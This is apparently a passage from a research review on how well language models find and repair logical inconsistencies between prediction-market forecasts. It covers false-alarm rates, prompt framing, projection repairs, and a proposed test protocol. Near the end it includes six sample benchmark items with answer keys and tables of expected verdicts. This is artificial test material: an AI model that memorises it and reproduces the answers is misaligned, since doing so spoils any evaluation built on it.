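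Checkers for policies are often less precise. *CLASH* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to screen policy documents for contradictions, with instructions to keep uncertain cases. It found 92% to 100% of the contradictions, but only 9% to 36% of its reports were correct, or roughly two to ten false alarms for each real contradiction. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best model and prompt reached 26% precision on contradictions within privacy policies. The specialised tools in the comparison reported five contradictions, all of them false.

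Low precision can be a deliberate choice. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a checker for police policies that accepts more false alarms to miss fewer conflicts, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but never sees a conflict the checker missed. This reasoning holds only if a person checks every report and there are few enough to check.

GPT-5 did much better when checking published AI papers for errors, according to *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). One GPT-5 call looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second removed false alarms. The researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 remaining reports, or 83%. This rate may not apply to all papers, because they sampled only papers in which the system had already reported a potentially serious mistake. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

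Planted errors can measure recall, but they can't show how many of a system's other reports are false. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 planted errors, acknowledges this limitation. If a system reports something that nobody planted, an expert has to check whether it is a false alarm or a real error in the original paper.

Newer models don't always raise fewer false alarms. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for faults such as ambiguity in engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, running each model 100 times. The median false-positive rate was 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% for GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, compared with 15% for GPT-4o from 2024. But GPT-4o found almost none of the real faults, while Opus found a third of them, and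 48% of its reports were correct. These were faults in single requirements, not conflicts between them, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous.

In the same study, precision varied widely with the material. GPT-5 was right in 39% of its reports on the space-station requirements. On a set that untrained students had written in 20 minutes, its published scores imply a precision of about 97%, probably largely because there were more faults to find.

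### Unrelated texts and invented rules

Models seem to report false conflicts more often between texts that have little to do with each other than between texts that agree. Zahweh and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on pairs of claims and evidence. It wrongly reported a conflict in 11% of the pairs in which the evidence supported the claim, and in 31% of the neutral pairs, in which the evidence neither supported nor refuted it. On a second set, 19 of its 20 false alarms were about neutral pairs, although these made up only a quarter of the pairs without a conflict. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found a similar pattern in an older type of model, which often reported contradictions between claims and irrelevant Wikipedia pages. This matters for forecasts because nearly all pairs of questions on an exchange are unrelated.

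Several of CLAIRE's mistakes match the causes in the first table. It confused people or things with the same name, compared facts about different periods and treated acceptable rounding as a contradiction. It also failed to separate viewpoints. Semnani and colleagues give the example of flagging "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round". This is much like treating two people's forecasts as one person's.

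Models also invent constraints. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that required colouring points so that no two connected points had the same colour. The most common error was to call a solvable puzzle impossible, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes relied on a connection that the prompt didn't list. A model checking forecasts could similarly call a coherent set of probabilities inconsistent because it assumed an implication that doesn't exist.

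Models make similar mistakes when they review code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected 4,190 explanations from models that had rejected correct programs. The largest group, 48%, claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example that would show it. About 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, and another 13% claimed a boundary error, such as confusing "less than" with "at most". Forecast questions about margins and deadlines have many such boundaries.

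More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether models could find plot holes in 414 short stories, half of which were unaltered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students in the study, with 76% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged a character who says he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tries several different suits. Increasing the reasoning effort from low to high barely changed o1's accuracy, which went from 71% to 69%. It raised o3-mini's accuracy from 55% to 63%, but lowered it from 53% to 45% on longer stories. These models are now old, so the results may not hold for later reasoning models.

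### Telling a model that there is an error

A prompt can cause false alarms by suggesting what the model should find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had a model check examples of step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained no errors. When asked a general question about errors, the model wrongly flagged 20% of the error-free examples and caught 31% of those with a missing step. When the prompt listed the possible types of error, the model caught 79% of the examples with a missing step, without more false alarms. When the prompt asked specifically about missing steps, the model caught 90% of them, but it also flagged half of the error-free examples and became worse at finding contradictions.

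Asking a model to explain and fix an error can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen gave five models correct and faulty programs with three different prompts. These are the shares of correct programs that each model rejected on one set of tasks, HumanEval:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
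| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't have changed the verdict. The request for an explanation seems to have made most models more likely to reject a program. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected the program but gave reasons to accept it.

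A prompt that assumes an error exists does less harm when errors are common. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked GPT-5 every day for a month to find an error in that day's featured article on Wikipedia. He judged that it found at least one valid error in 28 of 31 articles, so the prompt's assumption was nearly always true. If someone gave a model a consistent set of forecasts and told it to find the inconsistency, the only correct answer would be that there is none.

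*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compares asking a model the neutral question "Does this text have errors?" with telling it that the text has errors, sometimes overstating the number by two. To test for false reports of inconsistency, researchers could similarly tell a model that a coherent set of forecasts contains two violations.

### What reduces false alarms?

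One remedy is to have the checker look for a counterexample before it reports anything, as in the Pennsylvania example earlier. Failing to find one doesn't prove an implication, but the search makes the checker consider outcomes that models often overlook. Once the relation is settled, a program can check the probabilities.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) tested a related approach on the rules that AI models are supposed to follow. Before reporting an inconsistency, a model had to give a concrete case, argue that nothing could satisfy both rules, and argue that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. Each inconsistency that survived validation cost $11.12 to find this way, compared with $15.82 when the model reported inconsistencies directly from the same groups of rules. Giving a model the whole document and asking for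 inconsistencies produced none that survived. A common mistake was to overlook a nearby exception, and a model could easily do the same with a clause about death or cancellation in a market's terms.

Jin and Chen achieved a larger reduction by running the code. When a model rejected a program and suggested a fix, they tested both versions and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made it worse. Across the five models, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, but let through slightly more faulty programs for most models. The checks included the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. Forecast questions have no such tests, so comparing a possible outcome with the criteria would still require judgement.

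A second model can also review each report. In the earlier illustration, suppose the second model has the same error rates as the checker but makes independent mistakes. It would reduce the 927 false reports to about 19 and keep nearly all of the true ones, so about 39% of the remaining reports would be right. If it instead shared the checker's misunderstandings and accepted half of the false reports, only 2.5% of the remaining reports would be right.

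The measured benefits of adding a verifier vary. In the plot-hole test, it changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 76% to 74% on short stories and from 56% to 60% on longer ones. Even with the verifier, the model reported plot holes in 14% of the unaltered short stories and in 31% of 200 other human-written fairy tales, though some of those tales may have had real plot holes. Bianchi and colleagues don't separate the verifier's effect from that of the original checker. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), models can help remove false alarms from automatic bug finders, but they do worse on long code with complicated conditions, and resolution criteria can also be long and have complicated conditions.

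A verifier may be more useful if it has information the checker lacked. *CLASH* gives its verifier the five clauses before and after each suspect clause. For forecasts, the equivalent would be the full criteria and the time of each forecast. A program could also use the times to exclude forecasts made on different dates before a model sees them.

Letting a model answer "no relation" is sensible, but may not be enough to prevent false reports of inconsistency. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B could choose to label statements coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It mislabelled 10 of the 17 coherent examples and called 7 of the 12 underdetermined ones paradoxical. The published results don't include a version without these options, so they can't show whether the options helped.

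More specific instructions have sometimes helped. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), several models labeled too much code as faulty when they had no guidance, but Llama 4 reached 92% precision when given an exact rule for the type of bug. Zahweh and colleagues had less success with a second judge that they intended to be stricter. They told it to report a conflict only if two passages gave incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time, but it flagged 49% of neutral pairs on one test, compared with 13% for the original judge.

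Filtering by the model's stated confidence didn't work there either. On the two sentence tests, the original judge gave every conflict it reported a confidence of at least 0.85, so the 0.40 cut-off removed none of them. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), only 2% to 7% of cases were real conflicts, and any fixed cut-off either missed most of them or let through many false alarms.

A threshold on the size of the reversal is easier to justify because it can be based on how much the forecasts vary. Suppose two nested questions are almost equally probable, and each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the answers then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. Reporting only reversals above 7 points would produce false alarms for about 5% of such pairs, or 50 in 1,000. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require a threshold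 of about 13 points, which would miss many real mistakes.

Averaging helps more than raising the threshold. With an average of five independent answers to each question, a threshold of about 3 points would give the same 5% rate. But repeating one prompt may not produce independent answers. In the stock test described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave exactly the same answer when asked again, so a checker that only repeated the questions would have measured almost no noise. Rewording the questions would give a better estimate of how much the forecasts vary.

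## Does enforcing the relations improve forecasts, and what does a wrong one cost?

When a checker finds a reversal, the simplest repair is to move the two probabilities as little as possible until they obey the rule. If the relation is real, this always reduces the total squared error, although one of the forecasts may get worse. If the relation isn't real, the repair can make two good forecasts worse. In tests, repairs that use only the probabilities have made forecasts much more consistent but at best modestly more accurate. The largest gain came from a model that was also given the reasoning behind each forecast, and that gain didn't depend on enforcing the relations.

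### The smallest change that works

In the earlier reversal, the forecasts were 40% for "Talarico wins by at least 1 point" and 50% for "Talarico wins by at least 5 points". Projection replaces them with the coherent pair that minimises the sum of squared changes. The two forecasts in that pair are equal, so both become the x that minimises (x − 0.40)² + (x − 0.50)², which is the average, 0.45.

Yuan and colleagues use the same numbers to show that a projection can help or hurt an individual forecast, depending on the true probabilities:

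| True probabilities (at least 1; at least 5) | Error on "at least 1" | Error on "at least 5" | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%; 40% | 10 points, then 5 | 10 points, then 5 | 0.020, then 0.005 |
| 40%; 30% | 0 points, then 5 | 20 points, then 15 | 0.040, then 0.025 |

In the second row, the forecast for "at least 1" was exactly right and the projection spoiled it. The total squared error still fell by 0.015 in both rows. If d is the size of the reversal and g is the true probability of the broader event minus that of the narrower one, the total falls by

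d²/2 + d × g

Here both d and g are 0.10, so the total falls by 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015. When the implication is real, g can't be negative, so the total falls by at least d²/2.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general result that, if the constraints are true, projection reduces the total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts. Any mixture of two coherent sets of forecasts is also coherent, so the line from the original forecasts to their projection meets the line from the projection to the truth at a right angle or a wider one. The result then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

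The actual outcomes obey a real relation too, so the total improves however the questions resolve:

| Result | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talarico loses or wins by less than 1 point | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Talarico wins by at least 1 point but less than 5 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Talarico wins by 5 points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |

This guarantee doesn't hold for each question separately. If Talarico loses, the squared error on "at least 1" rises from 0.160 to 0.2025, so a forecaster who cared only about that question would have done better to keep the original forecast.

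### Enforcing a relation that doesn't exist

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 40% chance of winning the presidency, and a forecaster states exactly those numbers. A checker that thinks winning Pennsylvania implies winning the presidency will change both to 55%. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

so an error of 15 points adds 0.0225 to each score. The expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.2325 for Pennsylvania and from 0.24 to 0.2625 for the presidency.

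Other mistakes about relations have different costs. In each of these invented examples, the original forecasts are exactly right:

| Mistake | Correct forecasts | After projection | Added to each expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation taken for implication | Wins Pennsylvania: 70%. Wins the presidency: 40% | 55%, 55% | 0.0225 |
| Implication read backwards | Talarico wins: 60%. He wins by at least 5: 24% | 42%, 42% | 0.0324 |
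| Nested questions taken for equivalent ones | Talarico wins by at least 1: 48%. By at least 5: 30% | 39%, 39% | 0.0081 |
| Exclusive questions taken for complementary ones | Talarico wins by at least 5: 30%. Paxton wins by at least 5: 25% | 52.5%, 47.5% | 0.0506 |

The formula for the change in total error also works for false implications, except that g can then be negative. Projection still helps if the supposedly narrower event is truly more probable, as long as the true difference is less than half the difference between the forecasts. This matters for near-implications, such as the Pennsylvania pair in the second section, where a forecaster gave 12% to a Democratic win by 1.0 to 1.5 points and 10% to a Democratic win. Changing both to 11% reduces the total error unless the first event's true probability is more than 1 percentage point higher than the second's, which would require at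 least a 1% chance that three news organisations call the race wrongly. So a checker can reasonably use the near-implication to adjust the forecasts.

Enforcing a plainly false relation can add much more error, because two unrelated probabilities can be far apart. Correcting a 4-point reversal of a real implication reduces the total squared error by at least 0.0008. The Pennsylvania mistake in the table adds 0.045, which cancels the minimum gain from 56 such corrections. If the true probabilities in the real implications were 5 points apart, each correction would reduce the error by 0.0028, and the mistake would cancel 16 of them. It therefore makes sense to recheck the relation before a large correction.

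### Repairing forecasts from several models

Kotawala tested projection on systems that send related questions to different models. Each model's forecasts can be coherent even when the combined set is not. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but their probabilities added up to 250%.

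The main test used question sets from Paleka and colleagues and groups of Polymarket questions of which exactly one should resolve YES. Kotawala made each model's own forecasts coherent, assigned every question to one of four models at random, and then projected the combined forecasts. These are the resulting changes in Brier score:

| Relation | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Negation | −0.0137 |
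| "And" | −0.0076 |
| Exactly one YES | −0.0048 |
| "Or" | +0.0027 |

Kotawala attributes the worse result for "or" to a few sets in which the recorded outcomes didn't fit the relation. The increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but chance is a poor explanation for it. Projection onto a true constraint reduces the total error for every possible outcome, so if the scores cover every question in each set, some outcomes must have broken the supposed relation. Comparing the error before and after projection could also reveal false relations in other datasets once the questions resolve.

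Most of the benefit came from large corrections. The half of the sets that needed the smallest corrections showed no measurable gain, while the quarter that needed the largest improved by 0.054. The benefit to someone betting on the forecasts also depended on the betting rule. Projection raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, or about 12% per bet, when the bettor divided the money in proportion to the forecasts, but by only 0.006 with betting rules that corrected the inconsistencies themselves.

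Even with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the combined forecasts for the Polymarket groups were inconsistent, and projection improved the Brier score by 0.012. The paper gives both 0.0048 and 0.018 as the improvement for the earlier models on these groups, so it's unclear whether projection helps stronger models more or less.

Asking another model to reconcile the forecasts worked less well than projection. It cut the average distance from the nearest coherent forecasts from 0.214 to 0.028, but made 7 of 100 sets worse. Giving the models web search results slightly increased the average distance. Kotawala acknowledges that projection had an advantage in this comparison, because the projection program received the exact constraints while the models had to infer them from the text.

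### More consistent, but not more accurate

Paleka and colleagues built a similar repair into a forecaster called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and asks GPT-4o mini for both probabilities. It then finds the changes to the two probabilities that would guarantee a trader the largest gain under the logarithmic score described earlier, and returns the new probability for the original question. If a question is at 50% and a reworded version is at 60%, both move to about 55%.

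This doesn't guarantee consistent answers. When asked about the reworded version, ArbitrageForecaster writes a third version for comparison. If GPT-4o mini gives the third version 70%, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 65%, not 55%. Running the method again on its own answers reduces such gaps but quickly becomes expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten of their checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few checks.

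The table shows how often the forecasts failed each check on the news questions after four rounds of repair. "Total probability" is the rule for combining conditional forecasts from the section on "and" and "if":

| Check | No repair | Negation repaired | Equivalence repaired | Both repaired | Total probability repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Equivalence | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
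| Implication | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| "And" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Repairing negations greatly reduced negation failures and also helped with implications, but it more than tripled "and" failures and made the forecasts less accurate. This may be because models misjudge the negations of complicated questions. Suppose GPT-4o mini gives "A and B" a sensible 10% but its negation only 70%. The repair then raises "A and B" to about 18%, which may be higher than the probability of A alone.

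The equivalence and total-probability versions were 5% to 6% more accurate than the original forecaster, but Paleka and colleagues don't consider these gains reliable. The equivalence version averages answers to several wordings of one question, which could improve accuracy by reducing random error.

These results complicate the argument that consistency is a sign of accuracy. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that more consistent AI agents made better forecasts. It argues that individually reasonable forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if their errors are coordinated. That may be true of an agent whose forecasts are consistent because it understands the situation. But ArbitrageForecaster adjusts forecasts to make them consistent after they are made, without adding any information about which forecast is better.

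Sometimes the relation suggests which estimate to trust. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that combining a model's estimates for subgroups gave better results than asking it about the whole population. So when the two disagree, it makes sense to change the direct estimate instead of moving both towards the middle. But in Potash's problems, the answer calculated from the separate cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

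### Reading the reasoning as well as the numbers

Yuan and colleagues used the reasoning behind the forecasts to decide how to reconcile them. Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones, as described earlier. The resulting clusters contain about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts every question separately. For each, it gives a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. The search excludes prediction markets and anything published after the question's release.
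3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in the cluster and answers "yes" or "no" to one question. Its new forecast is the probability it assigns to "yes", divided by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no".

They fine-tuned Qwen on earlier questions to make its forecasts accurate, consistent and close to GPT-5.1's originals, weighting the three aims about equally. They then tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%). Violations fell by 89% for negations, 90% for sets with exactly one YES and 83% for nested series.

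They compared this method with simpler repairs and with versions that lacked one of its parts. Negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Violations in nested series |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Full method without the consistency aim | −9.7% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
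| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the fine-tuned Qwen | −5.8% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the constraints | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection may have improved the Brier scores so little partly because they cover only the original questions. The guarantee applies to the whole cluster, so much of the improvement could have been on the questions that Claude wrote. Projection also treats all forecasts as equally reliable, but GPT-5.1's Brier score was worse on the negated questions (0.176) than on the originals (0.152), even though each pair was about the same event. Averaging a good forecast with a worse one can make the good one less accurate.

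A model that reads the reasoning behind forecasts has a better basis for choosing between them. For example, the forecast for "at least 1 point" might be based on a candidate's problems within the party, while the forecast for "at least 5" is based on the polls. The model can consider both kinds of evidence for each question. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. The version without reasoning had also been trained on real outcomes, so training alone doesn't explain the larger gain.

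The relations themselves seem to have contributed little to accuracy. Removing the consistency aim made no significant difference to the Brier score. Neither did replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question, so several sets of reasoning were useful whether or not they came from different questions. The full method's accuracy advantage over averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.21), although its forecasts were much more consistent. Enforcing the relations made the forecasts more consistent without making them less accurate, which is valuable to anyone who has to act on several of them.

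GPT-5.1 did worst when the prompt listed the constraints and told it to satisfy them. Its revised forecasts satisfied every constraint but were 4% less accurate than the originals. This prompt included the original probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, so GPT-5.1 had to reassess the events with less information than it had used the first time.

This helps explain why Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy while ArbitrageForecaster did not do so reliably. ArbitrageForecaster had only the probabilities and a fixed formula, while Qwen had the evidence and had learned from past outcomes how to use it. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini and could search the web.

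### Training for coherence

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also found that the consistency part of a method can easily get too much credit. The experiment trained a model with both a penalty for probabilities that a bettor could exploit and a reward for accuracy. One measure of incoherence fell by a factor of 193, but a meaningful share of that drop came from the accuracy reward, which had already trained the model to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. The paper also warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they become "more confidently degenerate", which the measure of exploitability can't distinguish from real improvement.

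*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) imposes the rules of probability on a model's internal representations instead of its stated answers. In *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry*, a program works with sets of answers instead of probabilities. It picks the combination that the model rates highest among those that satisfy the logical constraints. If a constraint is false, the program may have to reject a correct answer.

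Yuan and colleagues' method also takes the relations as given, so its results may not hold when a model has to find them. Qwen's forecasts can violate a relation, so a false one might do less harm than it does under projection. But Qwen's training rewards agreement between supposedly related questions, and the experiments didn't include deliberately false relations.

The projection results give a rough idea of how many false relations would cancel the gain from a repair. Projection improved the Brier score by an average of 0.0042 per question. That average gain would have disappeared if false relations had instead worsened the score by 0.0225, as in the Pennsylvania example, on 16% of the questions. For many of the checkers in the last section, much more than 16% of reports were false.

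## How should these skills be tested?

A good test would use the same pairs of questions for all three skills, so that researchers could see which skill failed. No published study seems to do this. Gebele and Matthes tested whether models can find relations, and Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with them, but the two studies used different questions. The protocol below is an untested proposal that combines parts of those studies with some new scoring rules and checks.

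Official guidance supports testing the skills separately. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately. It has the backing of nine countries and the European Union, and builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released for comment in January 2026. The Network's guidance is written for people who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build new ones, so it supports the general approach but not the details.

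### Five tasks for each pair

| Task | What the model sees | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Two questions with full criteria, no probabilities | Which of the four joint outcomes are possible |
| Separate forecasts | One question in each chat | A probability |
| Joint forecasts | Both questions in one chat, in random order | Two probabilities |
| Verdict with help | Questions, probabilities and the correct relation | Consistent or not |
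| Verdict without help | Questions and probabilities | Consistent or not |

Each task needs a fresh chat so that the model can't copy the relation from an earlier answer. For the verdicts, the researcher should choose the probabilities and give every model the same ones. The prompt should also say that one forecaster gave both numbers at the same time and didn't round them, because otherwise a model could reasonably attribute a reversal to news or rounding.

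The pattern of mistakes then suggests which step is failing:

| Pattern | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Wrong relation, but right verdict with help | Comparing the criteria |
| Right relation, but wrong verdict with help | Comparing the numbers |
| Right relation and right verdict with help, but wrong verdict without it | Not working out the relation unless asked |
| Violations only in separate forecasts | No stable estimate from one chat to the next |
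| Violations in separate and joint forecasts | Not applying the relation when forecasting |

One pair can fit a pattern by chance, so the comparison should use scores over many pairs. Suppose a model identifies 90% of relations and gives 95% of verdicts correctly with help. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it should get at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of verdicts right without help, and slightly more because a wrong relation sometimes leads to the right verdict. A score of 70% would suggest that the model often doesn't look for a relation unless asked.

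### Asking for outcomes instead of labels

In the relation task, the model should label each of the four joint outcomes as possible or impossible and give a concrete example of each possible one. For "wins by at least 5 points" and "wins by at least 1", a 3-point win is an example of NO-YES. A program then converts the four labels into one of the seven relations, so the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets terms like "exhaustive".

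Saguillo and colleagues used a similar method with up to ten questions at once. Testing two questions is simpler because they have only four joint outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues had also tried telling the model that one statement was true and asking which others could still be true. That worked but took more requests, which matters less in a small test, so it would be a useful second wording there.

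The concrete cases help distinguish understanding from lucky guesses. If the case is a number or a date, a program can check it against both sets of criteria. Other cases need a human judge or a second model, and the International Network's guidance recommends comparing a sample of a model judge's decisions with human ones.

An outcome should count as possible, however unlikely, unless the criteria or a fact stated in the prompt rules it out. The annotation guidelines in *Know Your Limits* (2026) set a similar standard for contracts, under which one clause entails another only if the first guarantees the second, not if it merely makes it plausible. If the answer key marks each exception as realistic or remote, a program can also score the answers by a more tolerant standard, like the one in Gebele and Matthes's prompts.

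The test also needs a rule for voided questions. The simplest is to count a void as "not YES", which keeps the number of joint outcomes for a pair of questions at four. The forecasting tasks should then ask for the probability that a question resolves YES.

### Changing one detail at a time

Some of the pairs should come in twos that differ in a single detail. In each row of this table, A implies the first version of B but not the second:

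| Detail | A | First version of B | Second version of B | New relation of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Talarico wins by at least 5 points | Talarico wins by at least 1 | Talarico wins by at least 8 | Implied by |
| Deadline | A leader resigns by 28 February | The leader resigns by 31 March | The leader resigns by 31 January | Implied by |
| Place | A Democrat wins Georgia by at least 5 points | A Democrat wins Georgia | A Democrat wins Arizona | None |
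| Actor | Talarico wins by at least 5 points | Talarico wins by at least 1 | Paxton wins by at least 1 | Exclusive |
| Source | Talarico wins by at least 5 points in the certified count | Talarico wins in the certified count | News organisations call the race for Talarico | None |
| Endpoint | The high is 56° or 57° | The high is 56° or more | The high is above 56° | None |
| Void rule | A leader leaves office by 28 February | The leader leaves by 31 March | The same, but void if the leader dies in office | None |

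A model should get credit only if it gets both versions right. If it ignores the detail that changed, it will give the same answer twice and fail. Other edits should leave the relation unchanged, such as changing "at least 1" to "at least 2" in the first row. Without them, a model could do well by treating any unusual detail as a sign that the questions are unrelated.

### Six sample items

The first two items use Kalshi's criteria, which Capponi and colleagues reproduce in *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, the latest version of their study. The third, fourth and fifth are invented, and the last combines a real question with an invented one.

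1. A: Have the House impeached and the Senate convicted the president before 20 January 2029? B: Does Donald Trump leave office before 20 January 2029? **Answer:** YES-NO is impossible, so A implies B. The prompt should state that the Constitution removes a convicted president. Forecasts of 4% for A and 9% for B are consistent.
2. A: Does the president elected for the 2025–2029 term resign? B: Does Donald Trump leave office before 20 January 2029? **Answer:** All four outcomes are possible, so there is no logical relation. The term ends at noon on 20 January, and a resignation that morning would resolve A YES and B NO. Forecasts of 6% for A and 5% for B are coherent, but only if there is at least a 1% chance of such a late resignation.
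3. A: Does a particular official report put December's inflation rate below 4%? B: Does the same report put it below 3%? **Answer:** NO-YES is impossible, so B implies A. Forecasts of 90% for A and 80% for B are consistent.
4. A: Is tomorrow's high in Central Park 80° or more? B: Is it 84° or less? Both use the same daily report, and the prompt says to assume that the report appears. **Answer:** NO-NO is impossible, so the questions are exhaustive. Forecasts of 70% and 20% add up to only 90%, which is a violation.
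5. A: Does the Republican win the national popular vote in 2028? B: Does the Republican win the presidency in 2028? **Answer:** All four outcomes are possible. By the usual count, no Republican has ever won the popular vote and lost the presidency, but no rule prevents it. Forecasts of 48% for A and 45% for B are consistent.
6. A: Is claude-opus-4-6-thinking the top-ranked AI model at 10 AM Eastern time on 30 April 2026? B: Is it first on a particular named leaderboard at that moment? **Answer:** Disputed. Kalshi's rule for A didn't say which ranking counted, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded the question for that reason. The questions are equivalent if Kalshi used the named leaderboard, and a good answer would point out that this is unknown.

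### What the verdicts reveal

A model can give the right verdict while misreading the relation. To find out which relation it is assuming, a researcher can ask for verdicts on four different pairs of forecasts for the same two questions. Each relation produces a different set of verdicts:

| Relation of A to B | A 30%, B 48% | A 48%, B 30% | A 70%, B 80% | A 40%, B 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | consistent | violation | consistent | consistent |
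| Implied by | violation | consistent | violation | violation |
| Equivalent | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| Exclusive | consistent | consistent | violation | consistent |
| Exhaustive | violation | violation | consistent | consistent |
| Complementary | violation | violation | violation | consistent |
| No logical relation | consistent | consistent | consistent | consistent |

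Suppose A is "wins by at least 5 points" and B is "wins by at least 1". A model that reads the implication backwards will get all four verdicts wrong, while one that misses the relation will get only the second wrong. A model that calls everything a violation would give the same four verdicts as one that treats the questions as equivalent. A fifth pair, 50% and 50%, distinguishes these two models because it is consistent under all seven relations, so only the first would call it a violation.

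The test also needs violations of different sizes, such as 1, 3 and 10 points. A model that accepts a 1-point reversal but rejects a 10-point one may be applying the rule with an allowance for noise, despite the instruction that the numbers are exact.

### Real questions and human labels

The test should include real pairs from an exchange, because invented pairs are too tidy to stand in for them. Some should come from a random sample of all pairs, not only those a model has flagged, so that the test can measure what the model misses. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) checked a model's labels for news sentences that cite prediction markets by having two people independently code 303 items without seeing the labels. For one type of label, the model's precision was 98.7% by one person's judgement and 97.7% by the other's. But the sample contained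 only items the model had flagged, so the researchers had to use a separate set to measure what it had missed.

Even if a random sample contains no missed relations, many could remain in the pairs that weren't checked. If someone had randomly sampled 300 of the 40,057 pairs that Saguillo and colleagues' model judged unrelated and found no relations, the share of all those pairs that are related could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), or about 400 pairs.

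Two annotators should label each pair independently, with the full criteria and without seeing any model's answers. They should mark whether each of the four joint outcomes is possible, because they may agree that one question implies the other but disagree about the remaining outcomes. For example, Kalshi's question on impeachment resolves YES if the president "has been impeached" before 20 January 2029. The House had already impeached Trump in 2019 and 2021, so on a literal reading the answer was YES from the start. Kalshi presumably meant a new impeachment. If the question is paired with one on conviction, a conviction implies an impeachment on either reading, but both questions can resolve NO only if a new impeachment is required.

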